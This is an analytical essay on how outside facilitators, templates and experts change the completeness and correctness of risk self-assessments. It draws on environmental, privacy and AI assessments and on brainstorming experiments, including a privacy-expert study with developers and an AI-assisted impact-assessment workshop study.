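# Facilitated and unaided self-assessment: how outside guidance changes the quality of risk findings

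## Who writes the assessment, and what counts as a good finding

A risk self-assessment is an organisation's study of what could go wrong with its own project. Road builders write them about wetlands and noise, hospitals about patient records, and AI companies about the models they train. In an unaided self-assessment, the organisation's staff work without outside help and with at most a blank form to fill in. In a facilitated self-assessment, an outsider guides the process and questions the team, but the team still decides which findings to list and answers for them afterwards.

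When an outsider guides a team in listing the risks of its own project, the team might find risks it would have missed or drop some that were never real. It might rate the same risks as more serious, or it might produce much the same list, only better written. To tell these outcomes apart, we need to be clear about what the outsider did and what counts as a good finding.

### The range of arrangements

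There are several degrees of outside involvement between filling in a blank form and hiring a firm to write the whole report. The table lists them in order, using the example of a school that must assess the risks of a class trip.

| Arrangement | The outsider's part | On the school trip |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided self-assessment | None | Two teachers write down what could go wrong on a blank sheet |
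| Prompted self-assessment | Supplies a template, checklist or instruction, but no guidance | The teachers fill in the council's trip form, with its boxes for transport, allergies and water |
| Expert on call | Answers if the team asks | The teachers may phone the council's safety adviser |
| Facilitated self-assessment | Guides the process and questions the team | The adviser sits in on the planning meeting and asks what happens if the coach breaks down |
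| External review | Judges a draft | The teachers send their completed form to the adviser, who comments on it |
| Embedded assessment | Works inside the organisation with access like an employee's | An independent inspector spends a term at the school and reads its accident book |
| Assessment by an outsider | Writes all of it | The school pays a safety firm to write the assessment |

The order is approximate, because an expert on call contributes nothing if nobody calls, and a reviewer who can forbid the trip may influence the form more than an adviser who attends the meeting but says little.

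The timing of guidance matters at least as much as the amount. An adviser who is in the room while the team works can change which risks the team thinks of, and how widely it looks, before anything is written. A reviewer sees the document only after the team has settled the scope and perhaps the design, and if the team left out a risk, there is no passage about it for the reviewer to question. Review can still affect the draft earlier, because a team that expects a strict reader may take more care from the start. Advice during the work and judgement after it are in effect different treatments, so a study has to separate them to measure the effect of either.

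In practice, the office that guides an assessment often also reviews it. Under the European Union's environmental assessment law, *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), a developer can ask the permitting authority for an opinion on the scope and detail of its report, and must then base the report on that opinion. The same authority later examines the finished report and requests any further information it needs. According to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Environmental Consulting firms*, the city's Planning Department gives consultants guidelines, works with them on the documents and reviews the results. The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment writes both mandatory and voluntary advisory reports, and a public authority can request one at various points in the process.

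Studies also mix different kinds of outside guidance. *Practitioner perspectives on what influences EIA quality* (Morrison-Saunders, Annandale and Cappelluti, 2001) reported two surveys of practitioners in Western Australia, who named public pressure and regulators' expectations as the main influences on their work. Those expectations reached them through published guidelines, conversation and letters during the assessment, and binding legal conditions. If reports improve where regulators expect more, any of these channels could be the reason.

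### How teams write environmental, privacy and AI assessments

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study that a developer must complete on a project's likely environmental effects before the authorities can approve the project. IEMA, the British professional association for environmental practitioners, described the usual sequence in its 2011 report *The State of Environmental Impact Assessment Practice in the UK*. Screening determines whether the project needs an EIA, and scoping determines which effects and alternatives the assessment must cover. Specialists then describe the existing environment, judge which effects are significant and look for ways to avoid or reduce them, while the designers adjust the project as results come in. The developer submits a written report, and the authority consults the public and other agencies before it decides.

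Under the EU directive the developer prepares the report and must use "competent experts" to do so. Across the field, developers rarely carry out assessments alone, and consultants they pay seem to write most environmental reports. Owen's *Consultants, the Environment, and the Law* found that private consultants in California typically lead the research, writing and deliberation, and a public body makes the final decision. Under Los Angeles City Planning's *Environmental consultant list*, the applicant chooses one of the city's pre-qualified firms and contracts with it directly. American airports have worked differently. Under the FAA's *Best Practices for Environmental Impact Statement (EIS) Management* (2001), the federal aviation regulator selects the consultant and guides the work, while the airport signs the contract and pays.

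A consultant in this position is an outsider but is not independent of the client. The San Francisco supervisors recorded public concern about bias, since applicants there choose and pay the firms. But Owen found in his interviews that many consultants tried to act as trusted intermediaries between clients and regulators and wanted environmental law to work, though he warned against generalising to the whole industry. Even when an authority gives no guidance, the people writing an EIA are usually professionals who have written many before. Any improvement from an authority's advice therefore starts from a higher baseline than a team of engineers with a blank form would provide, and the result applies only loosely to a company whose own staff do the drafting.

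In a privacy impact assessment (PIA), an organisation studies how a system may harm people's privacy, before or during the system's design. Article 35 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a form of PIA called a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk processing. The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. *Data protection impact assessment in the European Union* (Kloza, Calvi and colleagues, 2020) sets out a template with eleven steps. The assessors screen the plan against the legal criteria, settle the scope, plan the work, describe the processing in detail and appraise the risks. Two other steps apply only in certain conditions, and three run alongside all the others. The assessors may be employees or a paid consultancy, but the controller stays accountable.

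The template is a nearly pure case of prompted self-assessment. Kloza and colleagues describe it as a form that guides assessors through the process, requires a written justification for every choice, and becomes the final report once filled in. They acknowledge that existing DPIA templates vary widely in quality, that many are unclear or incomplete, and that assessors need to think critically about any template they use.

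A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that the argument must be defensible and apply to a given context. The writer starts with a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For an AI model, one smaller claim might be that malicious users cannot get dangerous help because the model refuses harmful requests, with tests of the refusals as evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden on developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, who should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI still called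 safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

A capability report is a narrower document, in which a developer describes what a model can do and whether it has reached a level that calls for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff run automated tests with thresholds the company has set in advance, and compile the results into a Capabilities Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that deeper study is needed. Outside experts and evaluators take part mainly in these deeper studies. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches safeguards to each and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Through this process, the company concluded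 in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, so the procedure may change.

Anthropic has moved from Capability Reports to Risk Reports. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Capability Report from 2024 disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Since February 2026, its policy has called for Risk Reports, in which the company argues publicly how much risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), the company's specialists assess the risks and write the draft. They collect comments from colleagues and usually from trusted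 outsiders before two senior officers approve the text. Formal external review is a separate procedure, required only in some circumstances. A Risk Report may therefore contain outsiders' advice before its formal reviewers see it.

### What makes a finding good

Completeness is the share of the real risks that an assessment finds. Correctness is the share of the listed risks that are real and relevant. Computer scientists call the two measures recall and precision:

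- completeness = real risks on the list ÷ all real risks
- correctness = real risks on the list ÷ all items on the list

Precision and recall can differ widely. In the experiments behind *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), participants who searched software designs for flaws averaged 92.6% precision and 50.4% recall. Nearly everything they reported was a real flaw, but they missed about half of the flaws in the designs.

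A facilitator could move the two measures in opposite directions. In an example with invented numbers, a project has 20 real risks, and a team working alone lists 12 items, 8 of them real. If a facilitator then keeps asking "what else?", the team might add ten items, five of them real. If the facilitator instead makes the team defend each of its original 12 items, the team might strike out four, including one real risk.

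| Invented case | Items listed | Real risks among them | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 12 | 8 | 40% | 67% |
| Facilitator asks for more | 22 | 13 | 65% | 59% |
| Facilitator challenges each item | 8 | 7 | 35% | 88% |

Researchers sometimes combine the two measures into the F1 score, which is twice the number of real risks on the list divided by the total number of real risks plus the number of listed items. The team alone scores 16/32, or 0.50. The list that survived the challenges also scores 0.50 (14/28), although the two lists are very different. Readers told that a facilitator "improved" or "did not improve" an assessment therefore need to know which measure changed.

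The threshold for including a finding should depend on the stakes. If a risk could kill people, missing it is much worse than wasting a few hours on false items. But extra items also lengthen the report, and British practitioners told IEMA that the length of a typical environmental report reduces its value to most readers.

Neither percentage accounts for how severe each risk is. If four of the 20 invented risks could cause deaths and the team working alone found only one of those, its completeness for the most severe risks is 25%, against 40% overall. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study of security analysis in industry, dealt with this by sorting the reported threats into high, medium and low priority. The severity rating is also a finding and can itself be wrong, as when a team lists a fire but rates it minor.

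Sound reasoning is another quality of a good finding, since a team can name a real risk for a bad reason or for none. The same researchers separately marked a threat "insufficient information" if participants had put it in the right place but hadn't given a realistic attack or a weakness that would allow it. A facilitator who keeps asking "how exactly would that happen?" might improve the reasoning a good deal without changing either percentage.

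Agreement between assessors shows whether the result depends on who did the work. If two teams study the same project and their lists have only three risks in common, at least one team has missed many risks or listed many that aren't real. High agreement does not prove that the lists are complete, because teams that follow the same checklist tend to overlook the same things.

The last question is whether anyone acts on the finding, which is hard to tell from the report alone. IEMA found that EIA had a strong and growing influence on project design in Britain, but that this was poorly shown in the published reports. A team that finds a risk early and designs it out may list fewer risks than a team that finds it late and leaves it in.

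### Why the true list of risks is seldom known

In practice, hardly anyone knows how many real risks there are, unlike in the invented example, where the total was known to be 20. Risks concern events that may never happen, and whoever draws up the "true" list has blind spots too. Even direct testing is incomplete, and OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a frontier model can do. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, observed that many industries rely on numerical risk analysis, while far less academic research examines whether its results are valid.

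Researchers therefore use substitutes. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019), on the oil and gas industry, describes three: comparing an analysis with past accidents at similar plants, comparing it with a parallel analysis, and having technical experts examine it. Studies of self-assessment use versions of these, along with checklists. Each substitute can favour one arrangement over another.

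In security experiments the usual substitute is an expert's list or an expert's verdict on each item. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had teams of master's students analyse a newspaper publishing system with STRIDE, a method that supplies a checklist of threats for each kind of component. The researchers counted the threats that the teams reported wrongly and those they overlooked, and found that many went undetected despite the checklist. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many the students would have missed without the checklist. An expert list that is too short can overstate a team's completeness. If the experts behind the invented project had thought of only 15 of its 20 risks, including all eight on the team's list, the team's completeness would come out at 53% instead of 40%. If the facilitator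 knows what is on the list, the facilitated team has an advantage that it would not have on a real project.

Checklists of what a report should contain take little effort to apply and are easy to repeat, and much of the research on environmental reports depends on them. They show whether a topic is present but not whether the analysis is right, and they favor any team whose template had the same headings. Reviewers' grades can reflect the quality of the argument, but a reviewer who knows little about the project may reward good prose and miss that a risk was left out. Later incidents are the closest thing to a true test of the findings, but they come late and are almost useless for judging rare catastrophes. A risk that never came about may still have been real, or the team may have prevented it by finding and fixing the problem.

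## Why teams assessing their own work miss risks, and what an outsider can change

Suppose the two teachers planning the class trip leave a serious risk off their form. Perhaps neither comes from the area, so they didn't know that a dam upstream releases water at noon and makes the river beside the picnic site rise within minutes. Perhaps they knew about a pupil's allergy but didn't think of it, though both would have remembered if anyone had mentioned wasps. Or perhaps one teacher thought of the coach firm's bad record but kept quiet because the head teacher had already signed the contract.

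The form looks the same in all these cases, but the help that would fill the gap is different.

| Why the risk is missing | What can bring it onto the list | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| The team did not know of it | A specialist, local knowledge, records of past accidents | Telling the team to think harder |
| The team did not think of it | Time to list risks alone, a challenge to find more, headings for neglected areas | An expert who waits for questions |
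| The team thought of it and did not report it | An outsider with the right to publish, protection for staff who speak up, a payer other than the developer | A better brainstorming session |

Having an expert on call helps little even when a team misses risks because it lacks knowledge, since the team has to suspect a risk before it can ask about it.

### Forgetting what one knows

People forget much of what they know, even about their own affairs. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, then showed them a master list of 28 possible objectives and asked which were relevant. On average, the 62 students who completed the task correctly had listed 6.0 of their relevant objectives unaided and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw them. Of these students, 71% had left at least one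 of their five highest-ranked objectives off their own lists.

The students had recently made this decision themselves, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the gaps. But seeing a long list may lead people to choose aims they never really had, which would make the gaps look larger than they were.

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 MBA students list their objectives for a summer internship and then gave them a second chance to add more. Students who were only asked to review their list added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who first read a warning that people typically list less than half of their important objectives, and that most can find more with a little thought, added 2.77. Students who read the warning and were also asked for at least nine more added 4.87. The additions were about as important to the students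 as their original objectives. Students given categories along with the warning added 3.56, which was not reliably more than with the warning alone.

A facilitator's "what else?" therefore probably works best on a team that believes something is missing. But these students read the warning online, without a facilitator, and a template could include the same warning. A study that attributes extra risk findings to a facilitator should check whether the comparison team had an equally good prompt. The experiments also can't show how prompting affects correctness, because a student is the authority on what she wants, while a team can easily list a risk that isn't real.

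### Bias in Dutch environmental assessment

Assessors may simply forget a risk, but they may also overlook it because the project looks good on the information they have, or because they want it to go ahead. In *Strengthening Environmental Decision Making through Legislation*, Van der Zee (2023) asked whether EU and Dutch law do enough to counter four such biases drawn from psychology.

- *Judging only by what is in view.* People form opinions from the information in front of them, even when they know it is one-sided, and one-sided information makes them more confident than balanced information does.
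- *Overconfidence.* Estimates are too high, or the range around them is too narrow.
- *Confirmation bias.* People look for evidence that supports what they want to believe, without noticing that they are doing so.
- *Optimism bias.* People think an outcome more likely because they want it.

The first bias keeps risks from coming to mind. Overconfidence could end the search too early and distort the severity ratings. Confirmation bias and optimism make it hard to distinguish not thinking of a risk from not reporting it, since an assessor who hopes for approval may honestly never look for the survey that would count against the project. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, even argued that completed assessments cannot address such motivated reasoning.

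Van der Zee proposed three remedies. The first is more expertise, which helps people interpret evidence and see past a one-sided presentation, but she noted that training does little against the other three biases. TNO (2022), a Dutch research institute, also argued for changing how groups work together, because training people out of biased thinking takes so much time and effort. Van der Zee's second remedy is nominal group decision making, in which people generate ideas separately before combining them. The third is feedback. Weather forecasters predict well partly because they learn every day whether they were right, whereas consultants who predict a road's effects on a wetland may never hear what happened to it. Only one of her interviewees stressed the importance of monitoring projects after approval.

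Her evidence comes from laws, policy documents, court texts and earlier research, plus 11 interviews in December 2019. She interviewed four government employees, four consultants, two employees of the Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment and one European Commission official. She avoided words such as "psychology" so as not to lead them. The interviews support her worry about expertise quite well. One state official said that an authority may handle an assessment on a given theme only every other year.

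Van der Zee argues that the biases psychologists have found in experiments should affect assessors too. She did not measure bias in any report, and she calls for experiments on assessors themselves. Bias is therefore a plausible cause of missed risks, but there is no estimate of how many it accounts for. She also stretches the term "nominal group" to cover public comment on a finished report. The commenters may well think independently, but by then the assessors have settled on their list.

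### What happens to ideas in a meeting

Much firmer evidence supports having people list ideas separately. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, listed 22 experiments that compared groups talking together with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working alone. In 18, the people working alone produced more ideas. The other four, all of which used pairs, showed no difference.

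Diehl and Stroebe traced most of the loss to production blocking, meaning only one person can speak at a time. They gave 60 psychology students, in sets of four, 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Groups in one room averaged about 56 different ideas, while four people working alone produced 106 between them. The researchers then put other students in separate rooms with lights that showed who was talking. Students who had to wait until all the lights were off produced about 38 ideas per set if they could hear each other and 46 if they couldn't. Those who could ignore the lights produced 103.

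There were only three sets of four in each condition, but the gap is very large. A shortage of time doesn't fully explain it, since talk filled only 73% of the group sessions. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it disrupts the search for further ideas.

Fear of judgement had a smaller effect. In another of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, some students expected judges and fellow students to evaluate their ideas. When they also expected the researchers to score each person separately, sets of four working alone produced 66 ideas instead of 102, and groups meeting face to face produced 40 instead of about 53. When only the combined result counted, the prospect of judges made little difference. A facilitator could therefore collect risks anonymously, though this is harder to do convincingly if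 the facilitator's office will later review the report, as can happen under the EU directive.

A facilitator is also meant to keep dominant speakers in check. EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, has warned that project teams tend to go along with the consensus and that some project managers override specialists' objections. A facilitator can ask for written lists of risks before the most senior person speaks, and call on people who have said nothing.

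Some risks can be spotted only when people combine what they know. Suppose an engineer knows that a valve sometimes sticks, and a night operator knows that colleagues switch off a noisy alarm. Each problem alone is a nuisance, but together they could let a leak go unnoticed. Psychologists call a task like this a hidden profile. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, found that groups failed at such tasks because they shared too little information overall. Yet even groups whose discussion did no harm sometimes missed the answer. Even if a facilitator gets the team to share every fact, someone still has to see how the facts fit together.

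Stroebe and Diehl later concluded that even the best remedies for production blocking had only brought groups up to the level their members would have reached alone. If so, much of a facilitator's work in a meeting only makes up for losses caused by meeting as a group. But that conclusion may be too pessimistic for risk assessment, because the engineer and the operator need each other's knowledge, whereas the students all knew roughly the same amount about unemployment.

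### Risks that people see and do not report

None of this helps if the team already has the risk in mind and leaves it out. Sometimes teams do this only because they define risk or harm too narrowly. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals had recorded patient harm that the inspector general of the US health department had identified in an earlier investigation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of the 266 events were absent from the hospitals' own systems, and the inspectors couldn't tell for another 16%. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record such events. A clearer form might fix a good part of this without an outsider.

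Even when an organisation has captured a problem, it may not report it to outsiders. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals reported five of the 15 captured events that they were required to report to federal or state authorities. Fifteen is a small number, and these events had already happened. People can more easily justify not reporting a risk, because it may never materialise.

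In environmental work the pressure can be more deliberate. The news site upstart reported that in a survey of 220 Australian scientists, about half of the respondents from government and industry described suppression of advice on threatened species. The survey was opt-in, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey's lead researcher, Don Driscoll, said in Guardian Australia's *Australian scientists say logging, mining and climate advice is being suppressed* (2020) that consultants often had no recourse if someone altered their work before submission, because their contracts barred them from speaking publicly. A Canadian biologist told The Narwhal about a long fight with a consultancy over changes to his report. The provincial assessment office, an outside authority with its own say in the process, eventually recommended the monitoring system he had first suggested.

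### A model with two assessors

A small calculation shows how much an outsider could add. Suppose a team finds each real risk with probability 0.5 and an outsider finds each with probability 0.4. Then:

share that at least one of them finds = 0.5 + 0.4 − share that both find

If a team finds 50% of the risks and an outsider finds 40%, their combined coverage depends on how much their findings overlap. If their misses are independent, both find the same 20% of the risks (0.5 × 0.4), and together they cover 70%. If the outsider finds only risks the team also found, the overlap is 40%, and together they cover 50%, the same as the team alone.

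Even two assessors who never speak to each other are unlikely to find 70% of the risks between them, because some risks are obvious to everyone. Suppose half the risks are obvious and half are obscure. The team finds 80% of the obvious risks and 20% of the obscure ones, while the outsider finds 70% and 10%. Their averages are still 50% and 40%, but together they find 94% of the obvious risks and only 28% of the obscure ones, or 61% overall. An outsider with a different background may therefore add more than a better assessor who was trained like the team.

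The share that readers see also depends on how much of what the team finds goes into the report:

share of real risks in the report = share found × share of findings reported

| Invented case, with independent misses | Found | Share of findings reported | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team alone | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Team with outsider | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| Team alone, with better incentives to report | 50% | 90% | 45% |
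| Team with outsider and better incentives | 70% | 90% | 63% |

In this example, better reporting helps slightly more than adding the outsider. In general, getting the team to report everything helps more if the team currently reports less than 71% of its findings (0.5 ÷ 0.7), and adding the outsider helps more above that level. With the mix of obvious and obscure risks, the threshold rises to 82%. If the outsider sees nothing new, only better reporting helps.

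The table assumes that the team decides what to do with the outsider's findings, as in a facilitated self-assessment. If the outsider could publish everything it found, the report and the outsider's publication would together cover 58% of the risks, even if the team still reported only 60% of the risks that only it had found. The right to publish adds 16 percentage points of coverage, although no one finds any more risks.

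The model treats all risks alike, so it probably understates the harm done when a team leaves some out. A team has the most reason to omit a risk that could stop the project, which means the missing 40% of findings may include the most important ones.

### The case against outsiders

An outsider usually knows the system less well than the people who built it. If the outsider in the model found only 10% of the risks, the pair would find 55% at best, assuming their misses were independent, and the team would have spent hours explaining the project. A regional official told van der Zee that consultancies, too, had growing trouble seeing how the parts of an assessment fit together. A newcomer may ask about things that insiders have stopped noticing, which is a reason to choose someone who asks good questions, but those questions don't make up for missing technical knowledge.

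A more serious objection is that money can influence what an outsider reports. An employee of the Dutch commission, talking to van der Zee about consultancies that work for developers, quoted half in jest the proverb "who pays the piper calls the tune". *Challenges to EIA consultants whilst dealing with stakeholders in Punjab, Pakistan* reported that consultants there tended to compromise the quality of assessments to keep their businesses profitable. An outsider in that position may find more risks than the team would but report no larger a share of them.

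Outsiders may also narrow the search by arriving with a standard list. In one of their 2010 experiments, Bond and colleagues gave some students four sample objectives for choosing a business school, three of which concerned reputation or ranking. Those students later recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, against 7.9 for students who started with a blank page. The researchers advised people to write their own list before looking at anyone else's. A facilitator can easily follow that advice, so this seems to me an objection to showing a list too early more than to facilitation.

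The team may also leave the thinking to the expert. Diehl and Stroebe discussed an earlier experiment in which groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed that all the others had experience with such groups. The members may have felt inhibited or thought their own ideas dispensable. Either reaction would make it harder for an adviser to draw out what the team knows. On a real project, the developer remains accountable for the findings, which should limit the effect, but the students had nothing comparable at stake.

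### What the evidence can test

These arguments lead to different predictions about what happens when an outsider helps:

- If teams mostly forget what they know, facilitated teams should do much better than teams with a blank form, but only a little better than teams with a well-worded prompt.
- If teams mostly lack knowledge, a specialist should add kinds of risk that unaided teams never list, while a facilitator who is only good at running meetings should add few.
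- If meetings are the problem, teams should find more when their members write separate lists first, and a facilitator should then make less difference. Experiments with facilitated groups can check this directly.
- If teams mostly withhold what they find, facilitation should barely change the published reports, but changing who pays the outsider should change them a good deal. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat altered exactly that.
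- If timing matters, advice before the first draft should change which risks appear, whereas later review, such as the Dutch commission's, should mostly improve the reasoning and the severity ratings. A reviewer who regularly uncovers major risks that the team had missed would count against this.

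## Controlled experiments with templates, experts and facilitators

To test these predictions directly, researchers would give many teams the same project, randomly choose which teams get an outsider's help, and compare the findings with a list of risks the teams never see. None of the experiments below does all of this. The closest privacy experiment used professionals and three levels of help, but it measured their code. Another experiment measured lists of risks, but the help came from software.

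### Thirty developers and a privacy expert

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, invited 30 professional software developers in Germany to a laboratory and paid each of them €315 to work on a health app. Patients used the app to book appointments and share their records with doctors. The developers had up to five hours for four programming tasks, and three of the tasks contained a privacy problem under the GDPR:

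- Delete the account of a user who has asked to leave. The backups also contain this user's data, so deleting it from the live database is not enough.
- Finish a search function with which doctors look up past treatments for a disease. Unless the developer adds a filter, every doctor can see every patient's records.
- Write a function that emails advertisements to all users. The app has no system for asking their consent.

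The researchers randomly assigned 30 developers to three groups of ten. The control group worked unaided, from instructions that didn't mention privacy. The prompted group's instructions began and ended with reminders to comply with privacy rules. The supported group got the same reminders and could also ask a certified data protection officer questions through a chat window.

| Task | Control | Prompted | Supported |
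|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the account | 2 partly compliant | 1 fully, 1 partly | 2 fully |
| Search for treatments | 1 fully | 2 fully, 2 partly | 3 fully, 1 partly |
| Email advertisements | None | None | 2 fully |
| All three tasks | 1 fully, 2 partly | 3 fully, 3 partly | 7 fully, 1 partly |

In their abstract, Horstmann and colleagues report 3, 6 and 8 compliant attempts in the three groups, or 17 in total, but they also report that 79 of the 90 solutions broke the rules, which leaves only 11. The totals differ because they counted six partly compliant solutions among the 17 attempts but not among the 11 compliant solutions. The 79 also include tasks that developers never finished, so that figure somewhat overstates how often developers broke the rules.

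The control group produced one fully compliant solution, the prompted group three, and the supported group, which had an expert on call, seven. But each developer could contribute up to three solutions, and the fully compliant ones came from one, three and five developers respectively. If the help made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least as wide as one developer against five about one time in seven. The supported developers also worked about 46 minutes longer on average than the control group, so part of their lead may come from extra time. Horstmann and colleagues call the study qualitative and don't claim that its results generalise.

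Only four of the ten supported developers contacted the expert, mostly to confirm that a solution they had in mind was compliant. They produced five fully compliant solutions out of a possible 12 (42%). The six who never contacted the expert produced two out of 18 (11%), about the same rate as the prompted group, so the supported group's advantage was confined to the four who did.

That doesn't prove the expert's answers made the difference, since developers who care about privacy may be more likely both to ask and to get it right. Two supported developers removed the user's data from the backups. One had asked the expert whether this was necessary, but the other had already decided to do it and just told the expert.

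One developer held back from asking the expert because they were "kind of afraid of asking too much", and another because they wanted to get the tasks done. The developer who used the chat most apologised to the expert, which gave the paper its title. Six developers across the three groups said that in real life they would take privacy questions to an expert or a legal team, but at least two of them had just had an expert available and hadn't used the chat. People's statements about seeking advice therefore don't reliably predict whether they will seek it.

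The interviews afterwards are in some ways more informative about facilitation than the chat. The interviewers went through the tasks one by one with each developer and asked what privacy issues they saw. Of the 30 developers, 28 said that patient data should not be open to all doctors, although only nine had built even partial protection into the search function. Similarly, 22 brought up consent for the advertisements, but only two had addressed it. Most of the developers could evidently name these risks once somebody asked them about each task.

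A facilitator who had asked the same question during the work would probably have got both risks onto a list. However, the question was a strong hint, and it worked less well for the backups, which only ten developers mentioned. For a risk like that, a team may need someone who knows where personal data tends to remain. Some developers also noticed a problem while programming and carried on anyway. One doubted that emailing everyone was acceptable, but reasoned "okay, you want it, and then you get it."

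The researchers scored code, so a developer who saw a risk but ran out of time got the same mark as one who never thought of it. The results therefore can't be used to measure the completeness or correctness of risk findings. They also give little indication of how a facilitated self-assessment would have gone, because the expert waited for questions. Most of the problems remained even when developers had a prompt and could ask an expert. Developers' confidence was also a poor indicator of compliance. On a five-point scale, average confidence that the solutions were compliant was 1.5 in the control group, 2.3 in the prompted group and 2.5 in the supported group, but the only "extremely confident" developer of the 30 had no compliant solution.

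### Structured methods and an AI assistant

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) comes closer to testing the quality of risk findings, because its teams wrote lists of risks. It reports on ten 105-minute evaluation workshops with 54 participants in total. They were researchers, students and company staff who had signed up individually and acted as developers at an AI company. Six teams assessed a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support, and the other four assessed a medical system that monitors kidneys and helps allocate transplants.

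The teams used one of three methods. In free-form brainstorming, they started from a blank canvas. In Futures Wheel, they imagined that the product had become mainstream and asked what would happen next, then repeated the question for each answer until they had three rings of consequences. In Empathy Mapping, they picked two people whom the product might affect and wrote down what each would see, say, do, hear, think and feel. The kidney teams used only the two structured methods. Half of all the teams also had an AI assistant beside their canvas. Five raters then scored every benefit, risk and mitigation (a measure to reduce a risk).

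| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, no AI | Kidney system, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Plausibility of the risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Severity of the risks (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
| Mitigations listed | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Plausibility of the mitigations (1–5) | 3.31 | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.70 |
| Effectiveness of the mitigations (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.85 |

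The teams with the assistant listed 20% more risks for the chatbot, and the raters found those risks more plausible and more severe. They listed 10% more for the kidney system, with almost no difference in plausibility or severity, though the raters found the risks more specific to that system. The clearest gain for the kidney system was in mitigations, which doubled in number and scored slightly higher for effectiveness. Govers and colleagues reported an increase in total items of 48% for the chatbot and 22% for the kidney system, but their table of counts gives 41% for the kidney system.

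Even the small increase in kidney risks may not be due to the software. The two assisted kidney teams had 14 members and the two unassisted teams had 11, so the assisted teams listed fewer risks per person (3.3 against 3.8). Across both products, the assisted teams wrote 119 more items than the unassisted teams. The assistant directly generated fewer than a quarter of the ideas, which could be as many as 95 items, so it isn't clear that it led people to think of many more themselves.

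The researchers also noticed that people came up with more risks that were systemic or took years to develop, while the assistant mostly suggested risks from the model's own capabilities. A team that relied heavily on the assistant might end up with a longer but narrower list.

The finished assistant worked more like an expert on call than a facilitator. An earlier version had posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive, even "patronising", so Govers and colleagues made the final version respond only when asked. It could offer a hint, suggest a risk, sort the notes into groups or look up real incidents. Teams mostly used it when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said people were less critical of its suggestions under time pressure. Teams liked having it sort their notes, a routine part of a facilitator's job, but it had no access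 to their conversation, so it couldn't detect when someone had gone quiet. It ran mostly on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so a current model might do better on a specialised subject like transplants.

The scores are an imperfect measure of correctness. The raters came from a pool of 90 people who used AI at least three times a week and worked in law or AI engineering. They could presumably tell a plausible chatbot risk from a silly one. But probably few of them knew much about allocating kidneys, and they may have scored the two sets of kidney risks similarly because they couldn't tell good from bad. The study also had no reference list of risks, so the counts of 96 and 80 don't show how many risks both groups missed.

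#### Did structure help?

An appendix to the paper compares the three methods. Its chatbot figures cover 256 risks rather than the 176 in the comparison above, so they seem to include three earlier workshops with the prototype assistant.

| Method, chatbot only | Risks listed | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 |
| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 |
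| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

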